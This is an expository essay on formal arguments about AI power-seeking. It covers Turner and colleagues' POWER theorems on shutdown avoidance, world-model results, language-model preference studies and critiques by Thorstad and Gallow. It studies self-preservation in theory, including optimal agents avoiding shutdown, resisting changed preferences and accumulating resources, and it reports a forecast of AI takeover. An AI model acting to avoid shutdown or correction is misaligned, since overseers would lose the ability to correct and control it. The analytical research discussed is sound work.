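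Shah's construction doesn't refute Grace's argument. It shows that consistency is compatible with having no goals, whereas the hospital software starts with something like a goal and gets better at pursuing it. But the argument depends on there being pressure to remove inconsistencies, and the twitching robot faces none because it wastes nothing by its own utility function. In a system with a weak tendency towards some outcome, the pressure depends on how much the system wastes by being inconsistent and on whether anyone can remove the inconsistency. Developers might also leave a system somewhat inconsistent because that makes it easier to correct. Grace's argument is therefore a reason to think it more likely that somebody will build a system that meets the assumptions of the power-seeking theorems, but how much more likely is an empirical question.

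### What competence implies about world models

All the arguments so far start from an agent's preferences, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from what the agent can do. It proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whatever its design.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the transition probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the whole state. Its goal may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot has to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent also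 has a maximum failure rate δ (delta), which means that for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.81.

Given these assumptions, there is a procedure that estimates every transition probability in the environment just from the actions the agent chooses when given different goals. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, then

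|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses goals that make the agent choose between two incompatible alternatives. For example, if the workshop door opens four times in five, one could ask the agent to bring about either "at most 70 openings in 100 tries" or "more than 70", with a different first move for each. A competent agent will choose "more than 70". If one raises the threshold, the agent will switch to the other alternative at around 80, which reveals that the door's probability of opening is about 0.8. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the alternatives are almost equally likely, so the estimate has a margin of error.

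For this door and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 at depth 11 and 0.06 at depth 101. Greater depth can compensate for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves goals of depth 10,001 only a tenth as often as the best policy does still allows an estimate within 0.018. Rare events are harder to estimate, because the error can be large relative to their probability. For a transition with probability 0.001, the estimate from an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 101 could be off by 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself.

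Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent can be optimal at every goal of this kind while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. They tested the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about the worst case. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents became competent at deeper goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem. So the result seems to hold under some violation of its assumptions, at least in an environment this small.

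The requirement that the agent can get from any state to any other excludes permanent shutdown, because the agent could never leave the "off" state. The original example of the robot in the hall violates the requirement for the same reason. Full observation is another unrealistic assumption, since a language model observes only part of the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that don't observe everything.

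This theorem gives more information about what a capable system contains than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to attribute beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts completely at random, so attributing them doesn't show that an agent has learned anything. Their own result concerns the environment's true dynamics, and somebody with an accurate model of those dynamics could use it to plan for almost any objective. The theorem therefore supports the view that general competence brings with it much of what a system would need to pursue a harmful goal.

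The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't show that the system has a harmful goal, or any goal of its own, because somebody else supplies the goals as inputs. The same agent that goes to the library when asked will go into standby when asked, if it can reach that state. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent searches over plans. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. In principle, a vast table listing an action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. Such a table would be impossible to build, since even the environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 combinations of state and action, and therefore 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of fifty. A real system must calculate its actions more compactly, which may well involve search, but that is a conclusion about practical engineering and not part of the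 proof.

### Preferences in language models

Researchers have also measured how consistent real systems' preferences are. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave pairs of these to 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, and asked each model to answer "A" or "B" to show which state of the world it would prefer. They asked each question in both orders and repeated it to estimate how often the model would choose each outcome.

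They then fitted a utility to each outcome x, in the form of a bell curve with mean μₓ and variance σₓ². The fitted probability that the model prefers x to y is

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better such a formula fits the answers, the closer the answers are to a single ranking with some noise.

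The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle like the one in the money pump. The figure would be 25% if a model tossed a coin for each pair, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. In questions with free-form answers, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time.

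Another test relates more closely to instrumental convergence. The researchers described 20 small scenarios in which each starting situation had a stated chance of leading to a good or bad ending. For instance, one start might have a 70% chance of the good ending and another a 20% chance. The larger the model, the more it valued starting situations according to where they were likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the models may have been relying on familiar causal relationships instead of calculating each start's value from the numbers.

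The models' preferences give only mixed support to fears about power. Larger models had stronger preferences against outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, though some capable models were exceptions. Models had a moderate preference for other kinds of power, which didn't change with scale. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their preferences had changed, but Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show active resistance to change. Greater consistency therefore didn't come with a generally stronger preference for power, at least in answers to questionnaires.

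Critics questioned whether the method measures preferences, because the order of the options sometimes affected a model's answer more than their content did. The researchers replied that a model with no preference still has to choose something, and may express indifference by always choosing "A". Averaging over both orders turns that into a 50% preference for each option. This is a reasonable way to handle indifference, but the resulting utilities describe an average over many questions, while a deployed system makes each decision once, with the options in a particular order.

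The measured preferences may also depend on how much a model reasons before answering. The study's most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o implicitly traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a commenter quotes Mazeika as saying that letting models reason first brings such exchange rates much closer to one. If so, some of the measured preferences appear only when models answer without reasoning, and they would not guide a system that reasoned first.

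A more basic problem is that consistent answers don't show that a model pursues outcomes. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing could reproduce a fairly stable ranking of good and bad events without ever acting to bring the good ones about. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suggest that larger models have similar preferences because they share training data. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, use a method that depends less on models' stated preferences. They ask a model for its probabilities and for a decision in the same task, then work out which loss function would best explain the decision given those probabilities. This can test whether a model's decisions fit one consistent objective, although the model still makes them in an experiment.

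### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Stable preferences are of limited use to a system that can't act on them reliably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a system's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its behaviour differs between attempts. Suppose a heating system should set a room to 20 degrees. If it always chooses 23, its average squared error is 9, all from bias. If it chooses 17 half the time and 23 the other half, the average squared error is still 9, but all from variance. The researchers call the fraction of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second. A system that competently pursued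 the wrong goal would make consistent errors, like the first system.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025 or earlier, on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Variance also made up more of the error in long attempts than in short attempts at the same question, though both were about equally accurate.

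The results for model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were, if anything, less consistent, and those results were noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as the models got larger, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that these models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

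RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), objects that a ratio is a poor guide to danger. Suppose, in the heating example, that an old system has a bias of 3 degrees and a variance of 1, and a new one has a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09. The new system is more accurate and more consistent, yet its error-incoherence is 0.9, up from 0.1. A highly capable system could score as very incoherent because its few remaining errors were random. RobertM also notes that in another model family, Gemma 3, larger models made more consistent errors in four of five groups of questions.

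One of the paper's authors, replying to RobertM, agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment and that "coherence" had been a confusing word, but defended the result about length as extremely robust. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* disputes the interpretation of that result. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one. If so, the questions themselves would make the answers from long attempts more varied, and the experiment would show little about the models.

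Hägele and colleagues also argue from mathematics that optimisers should be hard to produce. Systems that optimise a fixed objective have measure zero among all possible dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time according to some rule), which roughly means that a system picked at random would almost never be an optimiser. RobertM replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and that developers don't pick systems at random. One of the paper's authors accepted the comparison and said the point was that developers have to work hard to get any such property. Developers are working hard to make systems complete long tasks, and the same author expects smarter models to act more like optimisers of the outcomes that developers trained them to achieve.

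## The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

Turner and colleagues (2021) prove that if a system follows an optimal policy in an environment with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. But "most" has an unusual meaning in the theorems, and many environments lack these symmetries.

### The two-room environment

The main example in the paper has eight states. The agent begins at the start, where it can enter a left room, enter a right room or switch off. Each room has an entrance and two spots, which we can call A and B on the left and C and D on the right.

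| State | Where the agent can be one tick later |
|---|---|
| Start | Left entrance, right entrance or off |
| Left entrance | A or B |
| A | A or B |
| B | A |
| Right entrance | C or D |
| C | C or D |
| D | C or D |
| Off | Off |

Moves always succeed. The rooms differ only in their second spots. The agent can stay at D indefinitely, but it has to leave B after one tick and go back to A. "Off" is a terminal state, so the agent can't leave it.

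Turner and colleagues describe the agent's options using visit distributions. A policy's visit distribution lists how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. At γ = 0.9, an agent that stays at A for ever makes 1/(1 − γ) = 10 discounted visits to A. An agent that starts at A and alternates with B makes 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 5.26 discounted visits to A and 4.74 to B, which also add up to 10. A policy's value is the sum of the discounted visits to each state multiplied by that state's reward. If A has a reward of 0.6 and B has 0.9, staying at A has a value of 6 and alternating has a value of about 7.42.

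The set of available visit distributions depends on the environment but not on the rewards, so it can serve as a list of what the agent can do. From A, the agent can stay or alternate between A and B. From C, it can stay, alternate between C and D, or move to D and stay there. Alternating between C and D is never better than staying at whichever has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated, and the proofs can usually ignore them. Alternating between A and B isn't dominated, because the agent has no other way to keep collecting the reward at B.

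### POWER

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they choose a probability distribution over reward functions and work out how well an agent in a given state could do on average. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V*(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E means the average over the reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't do anything about that reward. The weights on the later ticks are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per tick.

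For example, suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent at "off" collects the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so the POWER of "off" is 1/2. An agent at C can spend every later tick at the better of C and D. The larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so the POWER of C is 2/3.

The left room takes slightly more work. On the first, third and fifth ticks from now, and so on, an agent at A can be at the better of A and B, which gives it 2/3 on average. On the second, fourth and sixth ticks it has to be at A, because either it has just come back from B or it preferred A all along. That gives it 1/2 on average. After discounting, the odd ticks carry a share 1/(1 + γ) of the total weight and the even ticks carry γ/(1 + γ), so the POWER of A is

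(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

which is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. The entrance to each room has the same POWER as the room's first spot. An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. By this definition, going right seeks the most POWER and switching off seeks the least.

In a simple deterministic world, an older measure called empowerment depends on how many states an agent can reach in n steps. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary, and give an example where the measure's value keeps changing as n alternates between odd and even. POWER avoids this problem by using the discount rate instead of n.

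POWER can still give odd results because it assumes that the agent knows how to act optimally. Anyone who buys a lottery ticket could follow the policy of choosing the winning numbers, so the definition counts them as having the power to win. Turner and colleagues offer a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows about.

POWER also depends on the chosen distribution. If the distribution puts all its weight on a reward function that gives 1 to "off" and 0 to everything else, "off" has a POWER of 1 and both rooms have a POWER of 0. So the right room doesn't have more POWER than "off" for every distribution. The theorems establish that it does for "most" of them.

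### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions one can get by rearranging its rewards among the states. If the eight states of the two-room example have eight different rewards, the orbit has 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 = 40,320 members. The orbit of a distribution over reward functions is the set of all distributions one can get by rearranging it in the same way.

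Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the counting with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a nearby ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and eats either a cherry or an apple. As with the robot in the hall, the values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death is best in two of these arrangements. Swapping the value of death with that of the cherry or the apple in those two produces the other four. Each triple in the table gives the values of death, the cherry and the apple, in that order.

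| Death is best | After swapping death and cherry | After swapping death and apple |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

So survival is best in four arrangements out of six, and this would be true for any three different values.

The formal relation "for most" works like a vote in which every member of an orbit supports whichever of two things it ranks higher, and abstains if they are equal. One thing beats another "for most" reward functions if it gets at least as many votes in every orbit:

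(number of members that rank X above Y) ≥ (number that rank Y above X)

This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", because a tie is enough. In some of the theorems, the opposite relation also fails, so X is strictly ahead in at least one orbit.

These votes also can't establish a ranking of three things. In the two-room example, A has at least as much POWER as "off" for most distributions, and C has at least as much as A for most distributions. But Turner and colleagues point out that most distributions may not put all three in that order, because the two majorities can consist of different distributions.

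Turner and colleagues left open whether an environment with a million suitable symmetries would have a stronger tendency than an environment with one. Turner and Tadepalli proved that more symmetries can strengthen the tendency. If n permutations each turn every objective that favours X into one that favours Y, and no two of the resulting objectives coincide, then at least n times as many members of each orbit favour Y as favour X. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. If there were 999 ways to survive and one way to die, n would be 999. Turner and Tadepalli also extended the argument to decision-makers that don't optimise.

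The count gives every rearrangement the same weight, whatever reward functions developers actually use.

### How the proof works

The proof pairs each objective that favours the smaller set of options with a different objective that favours the larger set. In the two-room example, the pairing swaps A with C and B with D. This swap turns everything an agent can do from A into something it can do from C. "Stay at A" becomes "stay at C", and "alternate between A and B" becomes "alternate between C and D". Turner and colleagues say that the options at C contain a copy of the options at A. The agent has one more option at C, which is to move to D and stay there.

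Now take a reward function that makes A better than C. Let the rewards be 0.6 at A, 0.9 at B and 0.5 at both C and D, with γ = 0.9. An agent at A would alternate, which is worth 7.42, while an agent at C would get 5. After the swap, C has a reward of 0.6, D has 0.9, and A and B both have 0.5. An agent at A now gets 5. An agent at C could alternate and get 7.42, but it does better by moving to D and staying, which is worth 8.7. The general argument is a chain of three inequalities:

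A after the swap ≤ C before the swap < A before the swap ≤ C after the swap

In the example, the four numbers are 5, 5, 7.42 and 8.7. The middle inequality is the assumption that the original reward function favoured A. The other two hold because an agent at C can imitate anything an agent at A can do, once the rewards are swapped. So the swapped reward function must favour C.

Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so a swap can't turn two different reward functions into the same one. Every reward function that favours A therefore has its own partner that favours C, and at least as many members of the orbit favour C as favour A. There may be more that favour C, because the extra option at D can lead both a member and its partner to favour C.

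### The three results

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions in the same state and holds for every discount rate. Its main condition is that the options that follow the first action contain a copy of the options that follow the second. It has two conclusions, each with a further condition:

- The first action leads to at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions over reward functions, if the agent can't get back to its present state after taking the second action.
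- The first action is optimal at least as often as the second for most distributions, if the agent can reach the states that lie beyond the two actions only by taking one of them (or an action with identical effects) in its present state.

Suppose the first action also leads to an option outside the copy, and that option is the single best one for some reward function. Then both conclusions become strict, meaning that the first action wins outright in at least one orbit.

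Compared with going left, going right meets all these conditions. Neither room has a way back to the start, the agent can enter each room only through its own entrance, and the right room has the extra option of staying at D. So going right is optimal at least as often as going left, whatever the discount rate.

Proposition 6.9 doesn't cover the choice between going right and switching off. An agent that switches off reaches its final state one time step later, but an agent that goes right has to spend a step in the entrance before it can settle anywhere. No rearrangement of the states can remove this difference in timing. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetries the proposition requires are hard to satisfy, which is why they prove a second theorem that ignores timing.

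Theorem 6.13 covers agents that maximise their average reward per tick over an endless future, which is the case γ = 1. Only the long-run share of time they spend in each state matters, so any reward they collect before settling into a long-run pattern is irrelevant. The two-room example has six such patterns. The agent can spend all its time at "off", at A, at C or at D, or divide its time equally between A and B or between C and D.

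The theorem compares two sets of such patterns. It requires that the larger set contain a copy of the smaller one, and that the patterns in the two sets share no state with any undominated pattern outside them. Without the second condition, a swap could change the value of the agent's other alternatives. If both conditions hold, then for most distributions the larger set contains an optimal pattern at least as often as the smaller set does. The result is strict if the larger set also has an undominated pattern outside the copy. To compare the right room with "off", we swap "off" with C, which leaves D as the extra pattern.

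Corollary 6.14 concerns states where the agent can remain for ever. Suppose one policy is certain to end in one such state, and another policy is certain to end in a different one. Then, for most distributions, ending up outside the first state is optimal at least as often as ending up in it. If the agent also has a policy that is certain to end in a third such state, the result is strict.

The argument about shutdown follows from the corollary. "Off" is a state where the agent can remain for ever. In most environments, an agent can pass through any particular state on the way to one it prefers. For example, a robot that doesn't want to idle in the middle of a room may still walk across it. But an agent can't leave "off", so an optimal policy that ends up anywhere else must avoid "off" altogether.

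Suppose again that the rewards in the two-room example are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. For an agent that maximises average reward, the probability that switching off is best is about 24%, compared with 29% for going left and 47% for going right. An agent with γ close to 0 gives almost no weight to rewards after the next tick, so it picks whichever of the two entrances and "off" has the highest reward, and each is best with a probability of one third. Giving weight to distant rewards therefore lowers the probability that shutdown is best from 33% to 24%. The probability would be much lower in an environment with more places to go, falling to 0.1% if the agent could settle in any of 999 other states.

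Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to Pac-Man. If a ghost on the left is about to kill the player, going left leads to one "game over" screen, while going elsewhere could lead to thousands of other long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to go left, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

### Long horizons, observation and chance

Turner and colleagues prove the shutdown result only for agents that maximise average reward. POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They don't prove the corresponding claim about which actions are optimal, and leave it to future work.

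The theorems also assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes the whole state, and that rewards depend only on the state. Turner and colleagues say that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise.

The theorems allow random transitions, but these can break the symmetries, because a permutation can match two options only if their probabilities also match. Suppose the robot in the hall can either switch off or go through a door that leads to the workshop or the library with equal probability, and that all three outcomes are permanent. There are still two rooms and only one "off" state, but no rearrangement can turn "certainly off" into "half workshop, half library". The conclusion fails here along with the proof. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 9 and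 0 in some order. If "off" is worth 10, the door is worth 4.5 on average, and if "off" is worth 9, the door is worth 5. The door is better only if "off" is worth 0. Switching off is therefore optimal in four of the six arrangements, even though the door leads to more places, because the robot can't choose which room it reaches.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the conditions of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy. It can also prevent Corollary 6.14 from applying, because the corollary needs at least two final states that the agent can be certain to reach. In a version of their own Pac-Man example where one ghost always moved at random, a player who stayed alive might be unable to guarantee any particular final screen. Surviving would presumably still serve most objectives, but the corollary wouldn't prove it. Critics take this as a sign that the theorems apply to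 few realistic environments, while Turner and colleagues look forward to later work on options that are "almost similar".

### Loops and reversible steps

Because it requires an exact copy, Theorem 6.13 can also fail to apply when some options are loops. Suppose one door leads to a hundred rooms, in any of which the agent can stay, and another leads to two cupboards between which the agent must alternate for ever. The theorem doesn't apply to this comparison, although the hundred rooms seem to offer far more choice, because the pattern "half the time in each cupboard" has no copy among the patterns of staying in one room.

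Steps that the agent can undo are another disputed case. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards are between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A far-sighted agent therefore gains or loses almost no POWER by taking a step it can reverse. Theorem 6.13 doesn't imply that optimal policies tend to take such a step either. If a robot can always walk back, it can end up in the same places whichever way it walks first, so the two possible first steps don't lead to separate sets of patterns.

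Turner and colleagues say that the theorem applies cleanly when an agent chooses between two actions that lead to sets of long-run patterns with none in common, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. The action that leads to the larger set then tends to be optimal and to seek POWER. They expect such choices to be reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Shutdown fits well because an agent that is off can't reach any of the patterns available to an agent that is on.

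"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" suggests, as an informal example, that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because breaking it removes options. The strength of this result depends on the details. If the vase can only be whole or broken, and nothing else matters, there is no more than a tie between reward functions that favour breaking it now and those that favour leaving it alone for now. Every reward function that favours a whole vase has a partner that favours a broken one, and waiting before breaking it is never better than both breaking it now and leaving it whole. The proposition is still true, because "for most" permits ties, but it doesn't show that most reward functions protect the vase. If the robot could also fill the vase with flowers and leave it like that, two of the three permanent outcomes would require a whole vase, and most reward functions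 would favour leaving it alone for now.

The result can also change when the state contains more information. Suppose the state includes a log of every command the agent issues over a fixed number of steps, including commands that have no effect because the machine is off. Each command then leads to a different state, so there are as many possible logs after shutdown as after any other action. If rewards can depend on the log in any way, as many reward functions favour shutdown as favour any given alternative. This is the same freedom that let every behaviour maximise some utility function over histories. Defenders of the theorem can reply that the log is artificial, since a real camera stops recording an agent's choices once the agent can no longer move, and that people rarely want a machine to care about commands that do nothing. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on a view about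 which reward functions matter, which is not part of the theorem.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

POWER measures how well an agent can do, but this definition doesn't guarantee that optimal policies tend to seek it. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, an agent can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or north-east, to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Going north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, and going north-east with a probability of 2/3.

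A walk in the country can have the same structure. A valley path leads to two villages. A hill path leads to a third village and has a branch that joins the valley path. The hill path leaves more options open, because a walker who takes it can still reach all three villages. But if each village is equally likely to be the best one, then two times out of three the hill path is a longer way to get there. POWER averages how well the agent can do across many goals, and that average doesn't determine which action is best for the most goals.

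A corridor of five rooms, joined in a row by one-way doors, shows the difference even more clearly. The fifth room is "off", and the agent can stay in any room for ever. With independent random rewards and γ = 1, the POWER of the first room is 5/6, the POWER of the second is 4/5, and each later room has less. Staying in the first room therefore preserves the most POWER. But the first room has the highest reward with a probability of only 1/5, so the optimal policy leaves it and gives up some POWER with a probability of 4/5.

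Critics have used cases like this to argue that the paper gives no simple description of the environments where optimal policies seek power. Corollary 6.14 holds in the corridor, since the agent ends up in the "off" room only one time in five. But by the same reasoning, it ends up in the first room only one time in five, although that room has the most POWER. So in this environment agents tend to avoid permanent shutdown but don't tend to seek POWER at every step.

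### Proofs, conjectures and forecasts

The proved results are conditional, and their conclusions are majority claims. Turner and colleagues go further in their discussion, where they suggest that if designers tried to deactivate a misbehaving intelligent agent that maximised average reward, the agent would generally stop them if it could. This is a plausible extension of the corollary, but it needs a model of the environment that includes the designers, their switch and whatever the agent could do about them. In the two-room example, nobody else is present and the agent switches off only if it chooses to.

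Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. The paper doesn't prove this. Its model has only one agent and no quantity that represents resources, and an agent can gain options without taking anything from others. They write that they don't yet formally understand "if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents.

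Turner and colleagues make no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale, and they state that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents would do so at all. Turner (2022) also separates what he proves from what he predicts in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that he proves "reasonably broad conditions" for instrumental convergence, and then predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also estimates a chance of about 70% that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years, and says that the dissertation will not lay out the full case for this.

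A year later he added a note to his blog post about the theorems, *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*. He still thought its narrow technical claims were correct, but he now called it "practically irrelevant to alignment", because real policies aren't optimal and a reward function isn't a goal.

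## What "most goals" means and whether training follows it

The theorems of Turner and colleagues count how many rearrangements of a reward function favour each option. Even if real policies were optimal and systems took their reward functions as goals, we could not calculate the probability that a system avoids shutdown from this count without also specifying how likely a real system is to end up with each rearrangement.

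### Reweighting the six arrangements

In the Pac-Man example, death, the cherry and the apple share the values 10, 5 and 0, and survival is best in four of the six arrangements. If w is the chance of each arrangement, then

P(survival is best) = the sum of w over the arrangements where survival is best

If the six arrangements have equal weights of 1/6, the probability that survival is best is about 67%. But suppose a programmer wants a player that reaches the "game over" screen as soon as possible, and usually writes the reward function correctly. The two arrangements in which death is best might then have a weight of 0.35 each, and the other four 0.075 each. The probability that survival is best falls to 30%, although survival is still best in four of the six arrangements.

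If each arrangement that favours death is k times as likely as each of the others, the probability of favouring survival is 2/(2 + k), so the majority reverses once k is greater than 2. With n ways to survive and one way to die, the probability is n/(n + k). A larger majority therefore takes a stronger preference to overturn, but designers often have very strong preferences. For example, nearly every washing machine is designed to stop its motor after the final spin, although the motor could do countless other things.

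Knowing what designers want can also raise the probability that a system's goal favours survival. Someone who trains a player to get a high score in the ordinary game needs it to stay alive, so the goal they choose will almost certainly favour survival. Similarly, companies rarely pay for a system whose best option is to do nothing.

In a footnote to their definition of "most", Turner and colleagues note that people might expect designers to specify some members of an orbit more often than others. In their discussion, they write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under the conditions of their theorems. They add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they conclude that specifying one may be hard.

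Their appendix also contains a case where the count is a probability. Someone's beliefs about the rewards may stay the same however the states are rearranged, as they do if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The orbit of those beliefs then has only one member, so "for most" becomes an ordinary comparison of two probabilities. The figures of 24%, 29% and 47% for the two-room environment depend on such beliefs. Few people have them about a real product, where "the machine stops when its owner presses the button" and "the machine disables the button" are not interchangeable.

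If someone knows the reward function exactly, the theorems still apply, but the other reward functions in the orbit are ones the agent doesn't have.

### The agent that values being off

Thorstad's main objection to the theorems starts from such an agent. In his example, the agent in the two-room environment assigns 3 to "off", 2 to each spot in the left room, 1 to each spot in the right room and 0 to everywhere else, so it switches itself off. If we swap the values of "off" and D, it goes right, and if we swap "off" and A, it goes left. "Off" keeps the 3 in only one arrangement in eight. (It can also win with a 2, for instance if the 3 and the other 2 land on the entrances, where the agent can't stay.)

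Thorstad calls the rearrangements motivationally inert, because the agent acts only on the values it has. They would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Then its valuing being off would be a matter of luck, and anyone who trained many similar agents should expect most of them to avoid shutdown. But the theorems don't model training or how agents learn values, so they can't show that luck was involved.

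Thorstad compares the agent to himself. When an old lady wants to cross the road, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him prefer to rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. The four values can now be arranged in 24 ways, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. With twenty possible crimes, the fraction would be 20 out of 21. But adding crimes to the list hardly changes his chance of committing one, because his upbringing didn't assign the values at random.

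This is a good objection to inferring a probability directly from the count, but it doesn't supply the right probability for AI systems. We have seen how people with ordinary upbringings behave, so we are confident that most people won't rob the old lady. Nobody has comparable experience of highly capable machines. Thorstad argues that a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that switching itself off was better than disempowering humanity. He may be right, but the superintelligence might not act on that conclusion. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and accepts that someone could argue that a superintelligent agent would have the understanding but lack the motivation. He objects that users of the theorems assume this without arguing for it.

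### Dreamland

The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network, and each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The same theorem that implied most reward functions favour the right room now implies that most favour entering Dreamland.

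For an agent that maximises average reward, the probability that the harmless option is best rises from about 24% to about 97% if Dreamland has 100 states, the agent can stay in any of them, and the rewards are random as before.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the theorem. If they accept the result, the threat can easily be fixed by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would regard a hundred ways of counting sheep as much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but it gives up the argument from counting, because an agent could also regard many of the states outside "off" as much the same.

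Dreamland would be less safe in reality than it is in the model. A computer has to keep running to count sheep, so a system that valued counting sheep would have a reason to protect its power supply. That reason is absent in the model because nothing there can interrupt the dreaming. This makes the example weak as a practical proposal, but it still shows how much the conclusion depends on the number of states the modeller includes.

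Philosophers know this problem from the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. In Bas van Fraassen's example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of half a metre or less. For the same cubes, the answer is 1/2 if we spread our probability evenly over side lengths, 1/4 if we spread it over face areas, and 1/8 if we spread it over volumes.

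Defenders can reply that the states of an MDP are less arbitrary than that. States should represent the differences that a system's objective might depend on, and there are more of these differences in the world outside a switched-off machine's memory than in the memory itself. This is plausible for objectives that developers might actually write, but it is a claim about those objectives and needs evidence from outside the theorem.

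### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow works out how an agent would behave if its desires were random. He sets aside two doubts that he considers fair, that an intelligent machine might have no desires at all and that training it for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task than to want something else.

Gallow calls a complete way that things could turn out a world. A number D(W) represents how well the world W would satisfy the agent's desires. The expected utility of an act A is

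EU(A) = the sum over all worlds of D(W) × P_A(W)

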